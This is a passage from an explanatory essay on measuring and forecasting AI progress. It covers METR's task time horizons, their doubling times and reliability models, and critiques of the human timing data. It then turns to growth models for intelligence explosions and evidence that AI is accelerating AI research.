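|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (workers' evaluations) | 58% | 2.7 months |
| 0.33 (METR data, refitted) | 52% | 11 months |
| 0.6 (from METR's 80% horizons) | 45% | 20 months |

Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of task that the best models completed with a 60% success rate grew 47-fold, from an hour and a half to about 70 hours. But over the same period, their success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose only from about 60% to just above 70%. The failure rate takes 2.19 to 2.76 years to halve, depending on the length of the task.

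A kind of progress that is slower by one measure can be faster by the other. If an answer has to be better than an average worker's, the failure rate takes 4.51 years to halve instead of 3.16, but the task length doubles in only 1.6 months.

For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by success rates. They point out that if an almost flat curve rose very slightly, its doubling time would be extremely short, even though almost no additional work had become automatable. This is a sound reason to distrust doubling times when the slope is shallow. In about half of their job families, including legal work, the slope was indistinguishable from zero, so there was no measurable fall in success as tasks got longer and therefore no horizon to measure.

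METR's steeper curves make its doubling times more informative about success and imply much faster improvement. If a model completes half of the tasks of some length, then with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, a model released a year later should complete 86% of them. In the workers' evaluations, the figure would be 59%. Mertens and colleagues call sudden gains on tasks of one length "crashing waves" and gradual gains at every length "rising tides".

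It is not clear why the slopes differ so much. Random errors in the reported task lengths would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changes its slope. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have one definite result while their own are open-ended.

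The task design may also have contributed. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed. A report might take a person two days because she has to collect figures from five colleagues, but a model given those figures in its prompt has a much shorter task. METR's comparison is stricter because people and models start from the same instructions.

### Reliability and the constant-hazard model

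A 50% chance of success is too low for most work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI and that a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't address it. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon by an amount that depends on how failures occur.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. Its chance of getting through the task then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

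P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

In Ord's model, the 50% horizon h is the half-life, and the 80% horizon is h · log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap, with 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. The table compares Ord's model with a logistic curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of h | 99.3% | 98.1% |
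| One tenth of h | 93% | 88% |
| One fifth of h | 87% | 80% |
| h | 50% | 50% |
| Twice h | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times h | 0.1% | 12% |

The logistic curve is flatter, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. Ord's model would also produce a flatter curve if the chance of error varied between tasks. Some hour-long tasks might be easy for a model and others nearly impossible, and averaging over both would make length seem to matter less.

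*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides good evidence for such variation, using sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If METR's curve gave the right probability for every task and each attempt were independent, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. A 50% horizon therefore partly means that a model can do some tasks of that length almost every time and others almost never.

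How much users gain from retrying failed tasks depends on whether the model fails at random or always on the same tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, retrying each failed task once would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 75%, whereas retrying wouldn't help if the model always failed on the same half of the tasks.

Marcus is right that requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon, but it need not change how fast the horizon grows. If the curve relating success to the logarithm of task length has the same slope for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons keep a fixed ratio and double at the same speed. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon.

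At very high reliability, the choice of statistical model has a large effect on the estimated horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes under constant hazard, but less than four minutes on the logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at such high success rates.

### Errors in the human times

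METR's task lengths depend on whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make changes to METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A "one-hour task" therefore means one that takes an hour for a capable person who is new to the project.

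In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers this human comparison one of the weakest parts of the method, because METR used a very small and biased sample. Counting only successful attempts can also make tasks look too short. If one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after ten, the recorded length is two hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much such problems matter. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

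One would expect this of errors that affect all tasks equally. If every recorded length were half the true length, every true horizon would be twice the published one, but growth between models would be the same. An error that changes with task length is more serious. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, so that a tenfold increase in recorded time meant a twelvefold increase for an ordinary professional. A doubling time of 4 months would then really be 3.7 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

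### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by fitting a flexible curve for difficulty, which was required only to keep rising with task length. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

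The flexible curve also predicted results better than the standard method on all twelve measures of accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the families of related tasks, fitting their curves to the rest and predicting the missing results. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same curves, so the correction mainly changes the estimates for earlier models.

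Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each AI an ability score based on its results across all the tasks. Once shifted and rescaled, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). They matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring a general ability at these tasks and reporting it in hours.

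They do not dispute that the published horizons grew exponentially. They are partly concerned about the future, because difficulty may not rise steadily with length for tasks that take weeks. If difficulty again rises little with length in that range, horizons could grow very quickly with little improvement in the models. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall even while the models keep improving.

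### Test tasks and real work

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that METR's tasks differ from most jobs. A program scores the results, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and the model does not have to deal with other people. To see whether these differences distort the trend, the researchers rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is stronger evidence for the growth rate than for the horizons themselves, and a program could score even the messier tasks.

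Company data now allow a comparison with actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on the company's own research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve drawn through the middle of the two ranges puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This implies a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's. But the October value is well below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

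On the same curves, the 80% horizon was about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so it hardly grew. The odds of success improved more on longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. These 80% values are rough because they come from drawing a line through two points and extending it to tasks far shorter than those OpenAI reported. The results also depend on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

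Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work. He calculates that the 80% horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend predicted.

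His case is strong for the level of the horizon, but the evidence about its growth is more mixed. That evidence differs between the 50% and 80% horizons, and a few months of data from changing sets of tasks cannot establish a trend. As researchers come to trust agents, they may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

### The dispute over the logarithm

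People can disagree about what exponential growth in the horizon means even when the horizon is measured perfectly. For example, a test might have ten tasks that take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, and a model might pass every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. A score of five would give a horizon of 16 minutes, six would give 32 and seven would give 64. The horizon is an exponential function of the score because each task takes people twice as long as the one before.

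METR's formula has the same property. If we define a model's ability as log₂ h, where h is its horizon, each doubling of the horizon adds one point, and a doubling every four months is a steady gain of three points a year. Both descriptions predict the same successes and failures, just as Elo and ExpElo predict the same chess results. On this view, the horizon grows exponentially only because the human time needed for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty.

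Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*. He argues that we would need an interval scale of capability to say whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, and that no such scale exists. A small increase in a benchmark score might reflect a large gain in real capability, or a large increase a small gain. There is no more reason to think that equal steps in log₂ h are equal steps in capability than that equal steps in h are, so his objection applies to claims of linear growth as much as to claims of exponential growth.

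The best reply is that hours are useful whether or not they measure capability. ExpElo relabels chess results, but METR measures human time separately from the models' performance, and employers pay for human time. At $150 an hour, an 8-hour task costs $1,200 and a 16-hour task costs $2,400. When a model's horizon goes from 8 to 16 hours, the price of the largest job it has a 50% chance of completing doubles, whichever scale of ability one prefers.

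But the total value of a model's work doesn't necessarily double when its time horizon does. It also depends on how many jobs of each length there are, how much a failure costs, and how long people take to check the results. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of the horizon adds less than the last to the share of research that AI can do, because less human work remains. The price of human labour is still a good reason to measure horizons in hours.

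Task length also leaves out what the AI costs. METR has proposed another measure, the "expenditure horizon", that compares people and AI by how much they achieve with the same amount of money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* explains that it is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement, with the AI being better value below that budget and the person above it.

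METR tried this on the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, enough to pay for 22 hours of human work. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. It based the estimate on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's guess at the effort behind each improvement. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

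## Using doubling and halving times to forecast

A forecast from a doubling time needs four things: a current value, a rate of growth, the shape of the curve and a threshold. If growth is exponential with doubling time d, a quantity that now stands at H₀ reaches the threshold H* after:

waiting time = d · log₂(H* / H₀)

The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target level to the current level. For halvings, the ratio is inverted. For example, if the time a machine takes to do a task halves every two years, cutting it from one hour to one minute requires 5.9 halvings, or almost 12 years.

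### How the rate moves the date

METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 31 times as long, so the horizon has to double about five times to reach it. The table uses METR's three measured doubling times, and the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, to forecast when the horizon would reach a month and two longer thresholds.

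| Doubling time | One month of work (5.0 doublings) | One year (8.6 doublings) | Three years (10.1 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 | July 2029 |
| 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 | May 2031 |
| 2 years | Late 2035 | Early 2043 | Early 2046 |

The first three rates come from the same series, but the dates they give for month-long tasks differ by up to 17 months, and the dates for three-year tasks by up to three years.

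An error in the current value shifts every date in a row by the same amount. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That would shift the dates by about three and a half months at the fastest rate and eight months at 196 days per doubling. Requiring 80% reliability has a larger effect because horizons at 80% are four to six times shorter. Reaching any threshold then takes 2 to 2.6 more doublings, or 13 to 17 months at 196 days per doubling.

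Early results do not yet show which of the four rates is right. For three months after Opus 4.5, they predict horizons of about 11, 9, 7 and 6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes all four predictions. By the end of November 2026, the fastest rate implies a horizon of about 96 hours, six times the longest that METR's older tasks could measure reliably. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

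### Four shapes that start alike

The formula for the waiting time assumes exponential growth, in which the quantity grows by the same factor in every period. Logistic growth begins in almost the same way but levels off at a ceiling. Hyperbolic growth speeds up until the formula gives infinity at a finite date. Walsh adds a fourth possibility, a series in which each gain is half the last. Here all four start at 1 and grow by half in the first period:

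| Period | Each gain half the last | Logistic, ceiling of 10 | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 3.1 | 3.4 | Infinite |
| 4 | 1.94 | 4.1 | 5.1 | |
| 8 | Just under 2 | 8.2 | 25.6 | |

In Walsh's series, the gains of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to 1, so a system could improve itself infinitely many times without exceeding twice its starting level. This limit depends on the first gain. If the first step had doubled the starting level and each later gain were still half the previous one, the total would approach three times the starting level.

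The logistic and exponential columns differ by less than 3% after two periods, which is far too little to detect in a series as noisy as METR's. Raising the ceiling from 10 to 100 would only change the logistic value in period 2 from 2.19 to 2.24. A reader of Felten's first post, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, commented that many natural processes that look exponential are really logistic, and that the turning point is almost impossible to predict until it is close.

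Exponential growth is too slow for most theories of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad points out that a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most writers on the subject have therefore assumed hyperbolic growth, which is a much stronger claim.

### Bostrom's growth model

In Bostrom's model, according to Thorstad, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18. An equation that produces both figures combines two sources of effort. People contribute a constant amount, which would double the machine's intelligence in 18 months without any help. The machine contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence I, starting at the same amount:

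dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) · I · (1 + I)

Here t is in months and I starts at 1. The solution is:

I(t) = 1 / (2^(1 − t/18) − 1)

At 18 months the exponent is zero, so the denominator is zero and I is infinite. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7, the third 2.7 and the fourth 1.5.

The factor I in front of the bracket stands for Bostrom's assumption that each extra unit of intelligence gets easier to add as the machine improves. If every unit stayed equally hard, that factor would drop out. Growth would start at the same speed but remain close to exponential, and the machine's intelligence would triple in the first 18 months. The infinite result therefore depends on research getting easier, an assumption Thorstad disputes.

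### Why a speed explosion has an end date

The speed explosion of Solomonoff and Yudkowsky reaches infinity by a different route. If each generation of machines designs the next and is twice as fast as the last, and the first takes two years to produce, the total S is:

S = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...

Half of S is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which is the same series without its first term. So S − S/2 = 2 years, and S is 4 years. After ten generations the machines are 1,024 times as fast, and 1.4 days of the four years remain.

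Task-time halving on a fixed calendar has no such limit, because each halving takes two years however fast the machines have become. There are only two halvings in four years and ten in twenty. The task time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A speed explosion can happen only if the task that gets faster is the work of producing the next speed-up.

Even then, the time per generation has to shrink quickly enough. In a later essay on AI systems that improve AI, Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with finding that the speed need not double each time. If the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first, the twentieth 400 times and so on, the total time is still finite, at about 3.3 years. If the tenth is only 10 times as fast and the twentieth 20 times, the total grows without limit, reaching about ten years after a hundred generations and 15 after a thousand.

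Ord also thinks each generation probably has a minimum length, because a factory has to make the chips or a company has to train the model. Suppose three months of each generation can't be shortened. The generations in the example then take 24, 13.5, 8.25 and 5.6 months, so speed doubles three times in the first four years instead of infinitely many times. Later generations approach three months each, which is still extremely fast. Ord considers a similar sequence plausible: exponential growth at a human pace, a period of acceleration, exponential growth at a machine pace, and finally a ceiling.

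Felten wrote that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero, but Ord's analysis shows that this isn't enough. A measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third has a doubling time that falls from 7.3 months to 2.6. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would approach zero, but the measure would still be finite in every month. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the growth formula, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity.

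### The population forecast for 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Thorstad uses it as a warning about extending a trend. The population was 1.6 billion in 1900 and 4 billion in 1975. A simple formula of the same type is:

population in billions = 203 / (2026 − year)

The formula gives a world population of 1.6 billion for 1900 and 4.0 billion for 1975. The forecast was 15 years old by 1975, so the model seemed to have passed a fair test. But it gives 7.8 billion for 2000, when the population was about 6 billion. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the projection Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

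The failure doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth. Felten had written that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under the post that human population did so for most of history. Its growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but saw no reason why they must already have peaked. Ord similarly thinks that a hyperbola can describe a long stretch of growth well, even if something stops that growth before the date when the curve reaches infinity. But a forecaster in 1975 could not have predicted the slowdown from the curve's good fit.

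### Whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially

Some forecasters expect METR's time horizon to curve upward even on a logarithmic chart. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) gives the main argument. An AI that can notice and recover from its mistakes could keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the one before.

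Suppose an agent makes mistakes at a steady rate and repairs a share r of them. Only the unrepaired ones ruin the task, so the horizon is proportional to 1/(1 − r):

| Mistakes repaired | Horizon, relative to no repair |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87.5% | 8 |
| 100% | Unlimited |

The first doubling of the horizon requires the share of mistakes repaired to rise by 50 percentage points, the second by 25 and the third by 12.5. If that share rises by a steady ten points a year, the horizon becomes infinite after ten years. But the last few mistakes may be the hardest to catch. If the unrepaired share halves each year instead, the horizon only doubles each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The argument therefore holds only if there is reason to expect repair to become perfect, or nearly so, without progress continually slowing.

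The best evidence for it comes from software whose quality is easy to check. An AI can write tests for such a program and then revise the program until it passes. Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026 models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on tasks of this kind that need few new ideas, around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. In two very large software projects, an AI system completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low.

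These results don't carry over to all work. When the same system tried to improve an AI research result that people had already optimised, it made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. Redwood Research thinks that judgment is improving much more slowly than other abilities, and METR's November tests fit this view. The MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America treats whether gains on checkable work transfer to less checkable work as the central question. They may not, partly because reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

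Ord raises a different objection, that even a system with an infinite horizon could lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. An infinite horizon would mean only that the system does the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability. As in Hutter's chess example, the infinity comes from the choice of measure, since the horizon in the table above becomes infinite when the repair rate merely reaches 100%.

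The faster growth since 2024 is more likely to reflect a real change in the rate than a run of easy doublings. Nguyen and Fithian showed that some doublings are easier than others, with tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differing little in difficulty for AI. But models passed through most of that range before the end of 2024, so easy doublings there can't explain the fast growth afterwards. A single change of rate is consistent with the upward curve, but also with a move from one exponential to a steeper one.

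### AI that speeds up AI research

The rate could also rise because AI systems help to build their successors. METR studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic's index of benchmarks gave a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

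This is important evidence, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warns that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Unreleased models also affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about recursive self-improvement, thezvi grants that public models alone could also be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace.

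A speed-up measured over one year does not determine the future pace. Suppose a threshold is five years away at the old pace. If the pace stays at twice the old one, the threshold is two and a half years away. If the pace keeps doubling every year from there, the threshold is about 17 months away. If the recent jump was a one-time gain and the old pace returns, the threshold is still five years away.

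The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the report as a reason to expect much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The update defines this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

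A change that large after one report shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the assumed acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also says that slightly faster or slower acceleration can move the date dramatically.

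### Where to put the threshold

Forecasts of intelligence doubling have no agreed endpoint. Thorstad quotes a minimum target for an intelligence explosion of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Reaching it from the human level would take about 7 to 10 doublings, or 13 to 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years. But no one knows how many doublings separate today's systems from the human level, because no ratio scale of intelligence covers both humans and AI systems. Chalmers's standard is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which doesn't correspond to any number of doublings.

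"Human level" is also vague. Walsh asks whether a machine has to pass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. He sees no reason to expect runaway growth to begin at either point, although he accepts that it could begin somewhere. People can design AI systems, but it doesn't follow that a machine with human abilities could design one good enough to start runaway growth.

No point on a task-time halving trend marks when a machine becomes as capable as a person, because the trend measures only speed on tasks the machine can already do. A program that translates a page in two seconds instead of four is no closer to being able to run a company. For a task the machine can already do, a forecaster can set a practical speed threshold, such as replying fast enough for conversation.

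Time horizons allow more meaningful thresholds. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work for two reasons. First, they cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argues that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would exceed human performance at work such as writing large applications or founding companies. Second, new employees start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as they do. Ngo's argument concerns tasks of every kind, but Kwa and colleagues measured only software and research tasks, and they accept that a month-long horizon on those would be a weaker achievement.

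The AI Futures Project uses a different threshold, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know which time horizon corresponds to this, or whether any finite one does. Kokotajlo has lowered the horizon he requires from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, which at 131 days each brings the date forward by about seven months without any change in the measured trend.

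Because of this problem, Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no benefit counts as zero, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings bring it to 4, which corresponds to a fivefold speed-up. The threshold is easier to interpret because it refers to the work itself, but the current value is harder to measure. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence.

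### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their long-run trend to forecast when AI would reach month-long software tasks, and their central estimate was mid-2029. Their paper gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 in one place and an 80% interval ending in mid-2030 in another. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, they expected the date to fall in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in a trend drawn from seven models. Their intervals account for measurement error but not for future changes in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, to which they attributed most of their uncertainty.

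It is too early to judge the 2029 forecast, but progress since it was made has been ahead of the central trend. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Doubling every 207 days would have raised that to about five hours by February 2026, which is only the bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

Another forecast, for answers that models give without writing out any reasoning, has already turned out too slow. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers expected the 50% horizon for such answers to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they report that this model, released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Their full range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solves nearly all of their tasks. Even the low end is above the 7 minutes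 they had forecast for 2028.

Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Redwood Research also says it underestimated time horizons on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. It had assumed they would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now look more like 20 times as long. It expects horizons on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind to be years to decades at 50% reliability at the end of 2026, but probably only hours or days at 90% reliability.

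Other evidence suggests that forecasts have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the scenario. Both comparisons could be right, because AI can speed up research by helping people with many short tasks well before it can reliably complete long ones by itself.

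METR has been cautious about extending its own trends far ahead. In a safety assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR considered only the next six months and assumed no break in the trend. Over six months, a doubling time of 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 4, and one of 196 days by 1.9. Over five years, the same doubling times multiply it by about 1.5 million and 640, respectively.
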